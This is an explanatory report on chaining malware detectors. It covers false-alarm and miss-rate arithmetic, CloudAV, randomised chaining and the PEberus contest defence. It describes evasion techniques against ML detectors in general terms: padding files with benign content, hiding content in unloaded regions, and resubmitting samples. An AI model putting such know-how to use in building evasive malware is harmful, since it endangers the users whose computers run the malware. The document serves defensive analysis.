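# Chaining malware detectors so that a file passes only if all call it benign: gains, costs and limits

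## How a chain of detectors decides, and the arithmetic of its errors and delays

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers run it, for instance by stealing their data or encrypting their files for ransom. A malware detector is a program that examines a file and classifies it as malicious or benign. No detector gets every file right, so security engineers often apply several to the same file, usually one after another, in an arrangement called a chain. The strictest kind of chain accepts a file only if all its detectors classify it as benign.

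Commercial antivirus products seem to chain detectors in roughly this way, though outsiders have to infer the details because vendors keep them secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, give the usual order as a check against known malware, then a quick examination of the file, then a trial run in isolation. If one detector misses a piece of malware, another may still catch it. How much this helps depends on how often the detectors make the same mistakes, and adding detectors also brings more false alarms and longer waits.

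### Windows programs and how detectors examine them

Most of the research concerns Windows, which is also the target of most malware. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from the antivirus company Kaspersky, which detected about 360,000 malicious files a day in 2020, over 90% of them Windows programs.

A Windows program is stored on disk in the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file starts with headers, which tell Windows how to load the program, and a table of the sections that follow. The sections hold the code, data, icons, menus, and a list of the functions the program imports from libraries. Some files also have extra bytes at the end that Windows never loads into memory.

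The oldest way to recognise malware is by its signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) describes signatures as hand-written rules, each aimed at a small family of malware. These rules usually fail on new malware, even when it does the same thing as known malware.

Signature matching is a simple kind of static analysis, which judges a program from its bytes and structure without running it. Dynamic analysis runs or emulates the program in isolation and judges its behaviour. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, note that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can classify every program correctly. They still consider it an important layer because it can stop a file before it runs. Dynamic analysis needs a specially equipped virtual machine and much more computing.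 Raff and colleagues add that some malware can detect such a machine and suppress its harmful behaviour there.

Many static detectors now use a model trained on labelled files to score each new file, and they flag the file if its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. The detection rate is of little use without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every file has a perfect detection rate.

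Two learned models appear in many of the cases. Anderson and Roth built the first on EMBER, their dataset of 1.1 million Windows files. They reduce each file to eight groups of facts: general properties such as size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, section properties, how often each byte value occurs, how disordered the bytes are in different stretches of the file, and simple statistics about readable text. They then convert these into 2,351 numbers. The model consists of 100 small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. Training adds the trees one at a time, so that each one corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

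The second model, MalConv, is a neural network that Raff and colleagues designed to read a file's raw bytes, up to about two million of them, without expert preparation. It turns each byte value into a short list of learned numbers, applies 128 learned filters to the file in 500-byte stretches, and keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurred. Ignoring position makes sense because the contents of a PE file can appear in almost any order without changing what the program does. The last layers turn these strongest responses into a score.

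The trees detected slightly more malware than MalConv on the same test files. At a false positive rate just under 1%, Anderson and Roth measured detection rates of 98.2% for the trees and 97.3% for MalConv. At under 0.1%, the rates were 92.99% and 92.2%. These results are old, and Anderson and Roth acknowledge that the test was easy, because a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) required only five unrelated products to flag a file, and it included six file formats. Its newer trees detected 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate.

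### Malware altered to evade a detector

An evasive sample is malware that someone has altered so that a detector calls it benign while it still works. Better-known experiments on image recognition don't have this last condition, because a researcher can change any pixel and still have a picture. According to Ling and colleagues, an altered program has to keep a valid file format, the ability to run, and its malicious behaviour. Researchers can often calculate which feature values would make a model call a file benign, but then find no working program that has them. The reliability of a reported evasion rate therefore depends on the evidence that the altered files still work.

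A white-box attacker knows a detector's internals, while a black-box attacker sees at most its answers. A black-box attacker may still succeed through transfer, when a sample made to evade one detector also evades another. Transfer matters for chains because a sample that transfers to every detector in the chain will pass.

In the most systematic recent measurement of single detectors, *EXE-Bench* (July 2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 static detectors on the same files and scored each from 0 to 1 on four measures: accuracy on held-out files from the training period, accuracy on newer files, robustness and speed. The newer files dated from 2019 to 2022, at least a year after anything in the training data. To test robustness, they used black-box attacks to alter malware from a pool of 5,000 programs, and also tested the altered files on detectors other than the one attacked.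 The robustness score averages the detection rate over increasing amounts of alteration. The speed score falls as the average time per file grows.

| Detector | Accuracy | Accuracy on later files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

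BBDnn is another raw-byte network, and ResNet18 treats the file as a greyscale picture. The four detectors perform similarly on ordinary test files. On altered malware, the trees and MalConv perform very differently despite tying on accuracy, and ResNet18 fails almost completely. Apart from the trees and the BBDnn family, none of the 30 detectors scored above 0.19. BBDnn's score may be somewhat inflated because it reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file and, according to the benchmark paper, much of the altered content probably lay outside that window.

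So a designer who picks members for a chain by their accuracy could easily end up with one robust detector and several that attackers can fool at will. EXE-Bench covers neither dynamic detectors nor chains. It scores each detector separately, so a designer thinking of combining MalConv with the trees cannot tell from the scores whether MalConv catches any of the altered files that the trees miss.

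### Three ways to combine verdicts

Suppose a chain consists of a signature scanner, the EMBER trees and MalConv, and only MalConv raises an alarm on a file. Under the any-alarm rule, one alarm is enough to classify the file as malicious. Under the majority rule, the file passes as benign because more than half of the detectors must raise an alarm to block it. It also passes under the unanimous-alarm rule, which blocks a file only if every detector raises an alarm. If the trees had raised an alarm too, the majority rule would have blocked the file, but the unanimous-alarm rule would still have let it through.

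The any-alarm and unanimous-alarm rules are easy to confuse because both require all the detectors to agree, the first to let a file through and the second to stop it.

To see how the choice affects errors, suppose that three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of benign files and miss 10% of malware, and that their mistakes are statistically independent.

| Rule | False alarms per million benign files | Share of malware missed |
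|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10,000 | 10% |
| Any-alarm | 29,701 | 0.1% |
| Majority | 298 | 2.8% |
| Unanimous-alarm | 1 | 27.1% |

The majority rule misses less malware and raises fewer false alarms than the single detector, but an attacker who can fool two of the three detectors gets through every time. Under the any-alarm rule, the attacker has to fool all three with the same file, which is the reason to accept the extra false alarms.

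### False alarms add up

Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the false positive rates of the members. A benign file gets past detector i with probability 1 − fᵢ. If the detectors err independently, it gets past all n of them with the product of those probabilities, so the any-alarm chain has a false positive rate of

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of benign files, and their errors are independent, the chain wrongly flags 2.97%. With ten such detectors, the rate rises to 9.56%, or 95,618 false alarms per million benign files. When the individual rates are small, the chain's rate is close to their sum.

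If a chain of three detectors is to flag no more than 1% of benign files, each detector can flag only about 0.33%. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, which would limit each detector to about 0.033%.

A detector with a stricter threshold misses more malware. In Anderson and Roth's test, cutting the trees' false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raised the share of malware they missed from 1.8% to 7%. To match a single detector's false positive rate, a chain must set stricter thresholds for its members, so each one misses more malware than it would if used alone at that rate. Comparing a chain with a single detector at the same individual thresholds therefore overstates the chain's advantage.

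The rarer malware is, the more false alarms the chain adds for each extra malicious file it catches. Suppose a company scans a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones. With the rates in the table, one detector catches 900 of the malicious files and raises 10,000 false alarms. The any-alarm chain catches 999 and raises 29,701. It therefore adds 19,701 false alarms to catch 99 more malicious files, or about 199 for each. That ratio may be acceptable for a power station but far too high for a help desk.

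If the detectors aren't independent, as assumed so far, the chain's false positive rate can be anywhere from the largest fᵢ to the sum of all the fᵢ, capped at 100%. It equals the largest fᵢ when the detector with the highest false positive rate also flags every benign file that the others flag, and it equals the sum when no benign file is flagged by more than one detector. For three detectors with 1% false positive rates, the range is 10,000 to 30,000 false alarms per million benign files. Independence gives 29,701, close to the maximum, so assuming it is cautious here.

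### Missed malware and shared blind spots

For missed malware the same assumption is anything but cautious. Write mᵢ for the share of malware that detector i misses. The any-alarm chain misses a file only when every member does, so under independence its miss rate is the product

M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Three detectors that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%. Ten would miss one file in ten billion, which nobody should believe.

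Without assuming that the detectors' misses are independent, we can say only that M is at most the smallest mᵢ, because the files that all members miss are among those that the best member misses. For the three detectors, M could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the estimate of 0.1% that assumes independence is near the bottom of that range. In Anderson and Roth's test, the EMBER trees and MalConv missed 7.01% and 7.8% of the malware, at a false positive rate of 0.1% each. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.55%. If MalConv missed everything that the trees miss, the pair would still miss 7.01%, and MalConv would add only false alarms and delay.

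Reliability engineers studied this problem long before malware researchers did. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) consider two versions of a program that each fail once in a thousand uses. Both fail together once in a million uses only if their failures are independent, a claim they call "rarely (if ever) correct". Experiments with real software versions found quite strong correlation, which reduced the gain, but combinations were still much more reliable on average than single versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that one has to assess the actual dependence in each case.

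Detectors' misses can be correlated even if their developers copy nothing from each other, because some malware is harder to detect. Suppose that each of three detectors misses 2% of the easier half of all malware and 18% of the harder half, or 10% overall. Even if the detectors err independently on any given file, all three miss the average of 0.02³ and 0.18³, or 0.29% of malware. This is nearly three times the 0.1% obtained by cubing the overall miss rate.

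A chain gains less from added detectors if they share a blind spot. If all of them miss the same 1% of malware and err independently on the rest, with each missing 10% overall, three detectors together miss 1.07% and ten miss 1.00%. The seven additional detectors barely reduce misses, but they add about 66,000 false alarms per million benign files if each detector has a 1% false-alarm rate. Halving the blind spot would halve the misses. After the first few detectors, whether they miss the same malware therefore matters far more than how many there are.

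Tests of real antivirus engines partly support both the hope and the worry. For *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues collected 1,599 malware samples from decoy computers in 2008 and followed each for up to 30 days on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on every file it receives. They dropped the six worst engines and evaluated every combination of the other 26 under the any-alarm rule. No single engine caught every sample, but about 25% of pairs, 52% of triples and 99.9% of sets of ten did. No sample escaped 15 engines on the same day.

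That result is encouraging for unmodified malware, but the test favored the detectors because VirusTotal passes submitted samples on to the vendors, who could write new signatures during those 30 days. The samples were also all malicious, so the study could not measure how many false alarms came with the gain.

Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a new scan a month or more later. An any-alarm chain of all these products would have passed every one of the files on the first day. Because the researchers chose files that had escaped detection, the number does not measure how common such escapes are. It does show that even a chain of dozens of engines can miss malicious files.

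The 6,315 files that had fooled the antivirus products were also harder for a different kind of detector, the trees that Joyce and colleagues trained, though the trees still usually scored them above benign files. The trees gave a randomly chosen benign file a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one about 0.3% of the time on ordinary test files, and about 4.6% of the time when the malicious file came from the 6,315.

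Products may also miss the same malware because they share parts. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that uses antivirus results to work out a malware file's family, counts related products as one vote when they give the same answer, because vendors license each other's engines, belong to the same company or copy each other's detections. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, found 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, so a chain of those 11 would have fewer than 11 independent detectors.

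Measuring the combination itself avoids the guesswork of multiplying the tools' separate rates. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) does this by counting the malicious files that at least one of the chosen tools flagged. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a combination can do better than independence, since detectors whose failures never coincide would together miss nothing. They advise making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. A mediocre detector with unusual weaknesses can therefore be a better addition to a chain of malware detectors than an excellent one that resembles the existing members.

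### Why benign files take the longest

A chain that runs its detectors in sequence can stop at the first alarm, because under the any-alarm rule nothing later can change the verdict. The expected scanning time is then the sum of each stage's cost times the chance that a file reaches it:

T = c₁ + r₂c₂ + r₃c₃ + … + rₙcₙ,

where cₖ is the time that stage k takes and rₖ is the chance that no earlier stage has raised an alarm.

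The chance of reaching each later stage falls quickly for malware but stays close to 1 for benign files, since only a false alarm can end their scan early. For example, a chain might run a signature check that takes 0.01 seconds, then feature extraction for a static model at 0.26 seconds, then emulation at 8.1 seconds. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues measured the last two times. If the signatures catch half of the malware and the static model catches nine tenths of the remainder, a malicious file takes about 0.5 seconds on average. A benign file takes about 8.3 seconds when each stage has a false positive rate of 0.33%. If 99 of every 100 files are benign, the average over all files is 8.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent on emulation, so the slowest stage largely determines the chain's speed even if it rarely catches anything.

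Reordering the stages helps only with malware, because benign files go through all of them anyway. Running the stages in parallel cuts the wait to that of the slowest one, 8.1 seconds here, but saves no computing. A majority-of-three rule can stop as soon as two detectors agree. The unanimous-alarm rule can stop at the first benign verdict, so it is fast on benign files, where the any-alarm rule is slow. Some designers get similar speed by adding an early benign exit, which ends the scan after one sufficiently confident benign verdict. An attacker who can produce that verdict avoids the later detectors.

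## Many antivirus engines on one file: CloudAV in 2008 and randomised chaining in 2021

Engineers ran many antivirus products on the same file years before researchers proposed this as a defence against malware altered to evade detection. They wanted to catch new malware sooner, since any one vendor may take weeks to recognise a new threat. In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) describe one such system, which they built at the University of Michigan and ran in campus computer labs for more than six months. In 2021 a group at the University of Adelaide proposed a chain of antivirus engines to defend against deliberately altered malware. The chain uses randomly chosen engines, so attackers cannot know which ones they will face.

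### Ten engines behind a network service

CloudAV moved scanning off people's computers. A small agent on each computer intercepted every program before it started and sent unfamiliar ones to a central service, where ten antivirus engines scanned them in parallel and two other systems ran them in isolation and recorded their behaviour. Antivirus software has security holes too, so a malicious file can take over the engine that scans it, and each added engine gives attackers another program to target. CloudAV therefore ran each engine in its own virtual machine, which operators could replace with a clean copy if it was compromised.

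Oberheide and colleagues called the approach "N-version protection", after a technique in which separate teams write the same program, hoping to avoid making the same mistakes. They tested it on 7,220 malware samples collected in the year to November 2007. They updated every engine the day after collection ended, and counted a sample as detected if at least one engine flagged it. The table gives the average over all combinations of the ten antivirus engines.

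| Engines | Detected, malware under three months old | Detected, malware under a week old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 94.4% |

The 35% gain reported in the paper's abstract is the rise from 59.6% to 94.4%, measured in percentage points. Older malware left less room for improvement. Over the full year's samples, one engine detected 82% on average and ten together detected 98%. On samples a day old, the figures were 52% and 88%.

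The engines' misses overlapped heavily. Each of the ten engines missed between 21.5% and 60.4% of the week-old malware. If those misses had been independent, about one sample in 18,000 would have got past all ten, but one in 18 did. Some samples were probably so new that no vendor had a signature for them yet. If so, an eleventh engine of the same kind would have helped little.

Picking the right engines mattered more than having many. BitDefender, Kaspersky and Trend Micro together caught 93.6% of the week-old malware, almost as much as all ten. ClamAV, F-Prot and McAfee together caught 69.1%, less than Kaspersky alone.

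All these figures are for products from 2007 and ordinary malware that nobody had tuned against this set of engines. They are good evidence that different vendors miss different malware, but they don't show how well the combined engines would stop an attacker who looks for what they all miss.

### False alarms and waiting in CloudAV

CloudAV let administrators set how many engines had to flag a file before it was blocked. Oberheide and colleagues tested this setting on 12 harmless files that at least one engine had wrongly flagged, among them printer drivers and password recovery tools. When one engine was enough, the system blocked all 12 and caught 97.7% of the malware. Requiring two engines cut the false positives to five and the detection rate to 96.3%. Requiring four removed every false positive but lowered the detection rate to 93.9%, so about 270 more of the 7,220 malware samples got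 through than when one engine was enough.

Seven of the 12 false alarms therefore came from a single engine each, which is enough to reject a file under an any-alarm rule. The 12 cases don't give a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose these files after engines had flagged them and don't report how many harmless files the engines passed correctly. Requiring several engines to agree doesn't settle every case either. During the campus trial, several engines flagged PsExec, a remote-control tool that intruders also use, when a network administrator was using it for his job.

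CloudAV stored verdicts so that most program launches did not have to wait for its ten engines. The agent computed a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and looked it up first on the computer and then on the server. In one month, 50 lab machines launched about 1,300 different programs a total of more than 615,000 times. The service already had a verdict for 99.8% of these launches. An engine took 1.3 seconds on average to scan a new file, which adds less than three milliseconds per launch when averaged over all launches.

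The cache speeds up repeat scans of benign files, which an any-alarm chain handles most slowly. Altered malware has a new fingerprint, so it still gets the full scan. However, 1.3 seconds is the average for one engine, and a complete verdict takes as long as the slowest engine. CloudAV could also decide once enough engines had answered, but that is risky under the any-alarm rule because an engine that has not yet answered may be the only one that would have raised the alarm.

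Stored verdicts also go out of date. Oberheide and colleagues replayed a year of McAfee's signature updates and found that McAfee eventually detected 5,147 of the 7,220 samples, on average 48 days after their collection. CloudAV kept the files it had scanned, so operators could rescan them after each update and find out which computers had run a harmful file, though the harm might already be done.

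### The case for a chain against evasive samples

In *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining*, Crawford, Sun and colleagues (2021) consider a different opponent, an attacker who alters malware until a particular detector passes it. They argue that such samples rarely fool other detectors, so a chain of different detectors should catch most of them.

They cite tests by Song and colleagues, who ran an automated black-box attack on the EMBER trees and on MalConv. Of the samples that evaded MalConv, 10% also evaded the trees, and 23% of those that evaded the trees also evaded MalConv. Fewer than 5% of evasive samples transferred between detectors that use machine learning and detectors that don't.

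Crawford and colleagues then ran the same attack program themselves, producing 810 evasive samples against each model. Of the samples made against MalConv, 28% also evaded the trees, nearly three times the share they cite. A current EMBER model missed 47% of the samples made against another EMBER model. Because those two models are of the same kind, the 47% is a poor guide to a chain that mixes different kinds of detector, but it suggests that replacing a detector with a newer version stops only about half of the samples tuned against the old one. A second attack program, which they tried on at most 50 malicious files at a time, got past MalConv but never past the trees.

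Adding the trees would have stopped 72% of the samples made against MalConv, a substantial gain for one extra detector. The other 28% would still have passed, even though the attacker made no attempt to fool the trees.

Crawford and colleagues first propose a fixed chain under the any-alarm rule. They want each detector to be better than the others at something, because transfer tends to be higher between detectors that rely on similar features.

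They acknowledge that scans take longer and false alarms become more common, and that the design assumes every detector is effective in some way. They worry most about an attack on the chain as a whole. They expect attackers with enough computing power to produce samples that pass every detector, as long as the attackers can predict which detectors protect the machine.

### A random draw for each scan queue

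Their remedy is to make that prediction impossible by choosing detectors at random. Whenever the software starts a new scan queue, a batch of files waiting to be scanned, it draws a fixed number of detectors from a large collection and applies them to the queue under the any-alarm rule. An attacker has to prepare for the whole collection, while the defender runs only a few detectors at a time. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that scans are still slower, false alarms still increase, and the method still depends on having useful detectors. A useless detector does extra harm here, because each time it is drawn it takes the place of a better one.

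Running a randomly drawn chain saves time, but it catches nothing that the entire collection would miss. Redrawing the chain for every queue helps only by keeping attackers from learning about the defence. If they know nothing about it, a fixed chain picked once at random catches the same share of samples, on average, as one redrawn for every queue.

To estimate how well the method would work, Crawford and colleagues submitted 200 randomly chosen evasive samples from their set to VirusTotal, where 67 engines scanned them. They used the share of engines that flagged each sample to calculate the chance that a random group of engines would include at least one that flagged it. With five engines, the average chance of detection was 95%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. With ten, it was 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

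These high detection rates come from individually weak engines. If 45% of the engines flag a given sample, five engines chosen at random all miss it with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about 0.05, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.95. Engines that miss more than half of the evasive samples would therefore produce the headline result.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here even though the engines' errors are correlated, because the engines are drawn at random. For any one sample, only the share of engines that detect it matters. But that share differs between samples, and the average doesn't show by how much. If 45% of the engines caught each sample, ten randomly drawn engines would catch 99.75% of the samples. If all the engines caught the same 45% of the samples and missed the rest, the average rate per engine would still be 45%, but no number of engines would catch more than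 45%.

Crawford and colleagues' samples were much closer to the favourable case, but ten engines still missed 0.5% of them, twice what a uniform 45% rate would give. Most of the samples that get past a longer chain are those that fool more engines than average. The table gives the exact odds for a pool of 67 engines when the software never draws the same engine twice.

| Engines that detect the sample, out of 67 | Chance of passing 5 random engines | Chance of passing 10 random engines |
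|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 56.6% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 85.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A file that every engine in the pool misses passes every draw. Probably none of the 200 samples was like this. If the standard deviation describes differences between samples, one such file would have raised it to about 7 points with ten engines, but it was 1. Joyce and colleagues, however, collected 6,315 such files from VirusTotal. The row above, where only one engine out of 67 recognises the file, is nearly as bad for the defender. Running the whole pool always blocks that file, while a draw of ten lets it through 85% of the time.

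### What the VirusTotal experiment left out

The attack program had tuned the 200 samples against two research models, MalConv and the EMBER trees, neither of which is among the VirusTotal engines that scanned them. The experiment therefore measured how well the samples happened to transfer to commercial products. Crawford and colleagues point this out, and warn that an attack designed for high transfer could change the results significantly.

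That warning looks justified. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that replacing the target model with a retrained one reduced transfer but left the attack effective, and that attackers who worked to improve transfer could raise it much further. Transfer is low partly because attackers have not needed more of it.

Crawford and colleagues also report no comparison with the malware before it was altered. One of the two collections came from the attack program's public code page, so vendors may well have had signatures for the originals, and some of those signatures may still have matched the altered files. If so, part of the 95% came from recognising malware the vendors already knew. The researchers did not check the quality of their dataset either, so some of the 200 files may no longer have worked.

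The 67 engines are not all independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reports that Zhu, Shi and colleagues rescanned 14,000 samples daily for over a year in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). They found five groups of engines whose verdicts changed together, and concluded that vendors widely copy each other's labels. The calculation for the 200 samples still holds, because their scores already reflect any overlap between engines. But the overlap makes the pool easier to attack, since a sample that evades one engine may also evade related ones. If the pool contained the 11 products that *MalDICT* linked to the BitDefender engine, about 19% of all draws of five engines would include at least two of them.

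The largest omission is that Crawford and colleagues scanned no benign files, so their experiment does not show how many false alarms would come with the 95% or 99.5%. A lone alarm on VirusTotal appears to be weak evidence of malware. *Maat* (2020) compared ways of labelling Android apps from VirusTotal results, and found that on a recent hand-labelled set, requiring three or four alarms gave more accurate labels than requiring one. Windows programs may differ, but the seven CloudAV false alarms that were each raised by a single engine support the same conclusion.

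Drawing engines at random also makes false alarms intermittent. Suppose one of the 67 engines wrongly flags a harmless accounting program. A draw of ten engines includes that one about 15% of the time. If the scanner makes a new draw every day, it will allow the program on most days and block it on others, so the help desk would have trouble reproducing the fault. The chance of at least one false alarm within a month is 99%.

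Finally, the researchers calculated the detection rates from scans that VirusTotal had already run, without building the chain. So they have no scanning times for the proposed system, and no one attacked it.

### Attacks on randomised defences

No attack on Crawford and colleagues' exact design has been published, but researchers have attacked several related designs. The simplest attack works when each scan uses a new random draw: the attacker resubmits the same file in the hope that a later draw will let it pass. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". In tests on image classifiers, a randomised defence became less accurate as the number of attempts grew, while a version that reused the same random choices did not.

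If a sample has a 5% chance of passing each draw, 14 independent draws give the attacker better than even odds of getting it through at least once. At 0.5%, it takes 139. An attacker can get many draws by sending the sample to many computers. Suppose the 5% sample goes to all 1,000 computers in a company. A fixed chain of five engines, the same on every computer, would most likely block it everywhere. If each computer makes its own draw, the sample gets into about 50 of them. The average number of infections is the same in both cases, but separate draws are far better for an intruder who needs to infect only one computer. A shared cache like CloudAV's would help, since the first verdict on a file would then apply to every exact copy.

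Other attacks exploit knowledge of the pool. The theory is clearest for defences that draw a single classifier for each input, which *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) analyses. On some inputs, an attacker may be able to fool either of two classifiers but never both with the same alteration. Choosing between the two at random beats always using the better one only if the share of such inputs exceeds the difference between the two classifiers' failure rates under attack.

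Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers on the same 60% of inputs. On 20% of inputs a single alteration fools both, and on the other 40% the attacker has to choose which one to fool. Picking a classifier at random then fails on 20% + ½ × 40% = 40% of inputs, instead of 60%. Running both under the any-alarm rule would fail on only 20%, but would take twice the computation and raise more false alarms. Crawford and colleagues' scheme lies between these two, because each draw contains several detectors that must all be fooled. It also depends on alterations that fool one detector often failing against another, even when the attacker is trying to fool both.

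Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that if five classifiers are equally vulnerable, choosing one at random can cut the attacker's success to a fifth at best, and only if no alteration fools two at once. They consider this very hard to approach in practice, because alterations that fool one classifier often fool others. Their earlier paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), shows how easily testers can overrate such defences. In it, they re-examined image classifiers whose random selection had seemed to bring large gains, and found them more vulnerable than a single model trained to resist attacks. In the later paper, they did train randomised groups that beat single models, but all of this evidence comes from images.

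Before Crawford and colleagues, *RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) tried random switching with detectors that watch a running program's effect on the processor. Switching unpredictably among up to six detectors made the defence harder to copy and to evade, and more varied detectors made it harder still. An attacker who knew exactly which detectors were in the pool could still evade it. As a possible remedy, Khasawneh and colleagues suggested drawing random subsets from a much larger set of candidates, which is close to what Crawford and colleagues later proposed.

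Rashid and Such ran the broadest test on malware in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023). They used Android and Windows data to attack four defences that change or switch their models over time. Attackers achieved high evasion rates even when they saw only the verdicts and did not know that the defence was switching. Two of the four defences hardly changed in practice and did no better than ordinary ones. *StratDef* (2022), the researchers' own earlier design, was one of the stronger defences and switches strategically among different kinds of models. It resisted transferred attacks comparatively well, but some attackers who knew more about the features and training data still evaded it often.

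These attacks altered lists of program features and checked only that the changes were permissible, so the success rates may be higher than working malware would achieve. The ranking of the defences is probably more reliable. Rashid and Such recommend combining models from different families and changing them on a schedule that users' queries cannot influence. A pool of commercial engines might offer more varied models than the defences they attacked, provided that engines sold under different names also work differently.

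## PEberus: a chain tested by independent attackers in Microsoft's 2020 competition

In 2020 a team from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany entered PEberus, a chain of static detectors that flags a file if any one of them does, in a public contest that Microsoft sponsored. Outside attackers tried to get malware past PEberus and two other defences. PEberus let through the fewest evasive samples and won, but one team of attackers still got all 50 of the contest's malware samples past it.

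### The rules

The 2020 contest was the second. In the first, in 2019, the organisers gave attackers full access to three static detectors. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) lists them as the EMBER trees, MalConv and a version of MalConv that counts only evidence of malice. According to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), several researchers found ways to bypass all three at once. An any-alarm chain of the three would have passed those files too.

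For the 2020 competition, Microsoft invited contestants to submit their own defences and made the attacks black-box, so attackers could submit a file and learn only whether a defence classified it as malicious or benign. To qualify, a defence had to flag no more than 1% of benign files, detect at least 90% of malware and respond within five seconds.

The security company CUJO AI, which helped run the contest, reports in *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* that about 60 people registered but the contest received only two valid defences. The organisers added the EMBER trees as a third. They picked 50 malware samples that all three defences detected, so a sample could later get through only because someone had altered it.

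Attackers had six weeks, from early August to mid-September. They earned a point for each sample they got past each defence, up to 150, and the number of queries broke ties. The organisers ran the altered files in isolation to check that they still behaved like the originals. In the last five days, a bug made the system accept even files that crashed. Another contestant overtook the leaders because of this, and the organisers later corrected the ranking.

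### The parts of PEberus

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of detectors that check for different things, and any one of them can flag a file. Several are models based on EMBER that use different features, so an alteration that lowers one model's score may leave another's unchanged.

Another part is a monotonic model, whose malware score can rise but never fall when content is added to a file. Attackers often try to make malware look harmless by adding content typical of benign programs, but that doesn't work against this model. They have to remove or hide whatever made the file suspicious.

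The drawback of a monotonic model is that it ignores every sign that a file is benign. Microsoft added such models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It found that they detected less malware overall than ordinary models, so it ran them alongside the ordinary ones. One of them blocked malware that the others missed on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence, from real use, that a weaker detector can be worth adding if it has different weaknesses. But Microsoft feeds the verdicts into another model instead of using the any-alarm rule, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms a monotonic model would add to a chain like PEberus.

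PEberus also uses signatures. A signature that matches part of a file still matches no matter how much benign content surrounds it, so signatures in a chain can catch padded malware that the learned models miss.

PEberus also checks directly for signs that an attacker has exploited what Quiring and colleagues call the semantic gap, the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what the file does when it runs. Windows ignores some areas of a program file, but many static models read them, so an attacker can fill them with misleading content without breaking the program. A later contestant who borrowed these checks lists the signs as duplicated sections and extra bytes between or after the sections.

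The last part is a query monitor, which compares each new file with earlier ones. An attacker who can see only yes-or-no answers usually has to submit many slightly different versions of the same file. A detector that judges each version separately may eventually pass one, but the monitor can flag that version because it resembles a file the chain has already caught.

### What the limits ruled out

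Quiring and colleagues left out dynamic analysis because it could not be done in five seconds. The emulation that Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues later measured took 8.1 seconds per file. Even static analysis could be too slow. The other defending team, from the SECRET (2020) research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, found that its first program for reading PE files took more than five seconds on some samples, so it had to switch to another that took about two.

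The 1% limit applied to the whole chain, so under the any-alarm rule, false alarms from every part counted toward it. Quiring and colleagues therefore kept only signatures that matched malware and no benign files in their data. They also had the monitor store only files that the chain had flagged, because a monitor that stored everything could raise an alarm on the second of two nearly identical versions of a harmless program.

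PEberus met both accuracy limits on the organisers' hidden test files, with a detection rate of at least 90% and a false positive rate of at most 1%. Quiring and colleagues do not report the exact rates.

The defences may have done worse on other benign files. SECRET reports that they flagged most of the files tested from the Windows system folder, and it recommends that the organisers check for false alarms at every stage in future. It doesn't give separate figures for each defence, so PEberus may have flagged fewer of these files than the others did.

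SECRET's figures for its own model are also puzzling. It reports that the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to under 0.1% when files were accepted as benign only if the model's confidence was at least 80%. But a stricter test for accepting files cannot reduce the number of benign files flagged as malware, so the two figures are probably rates of missed malware.

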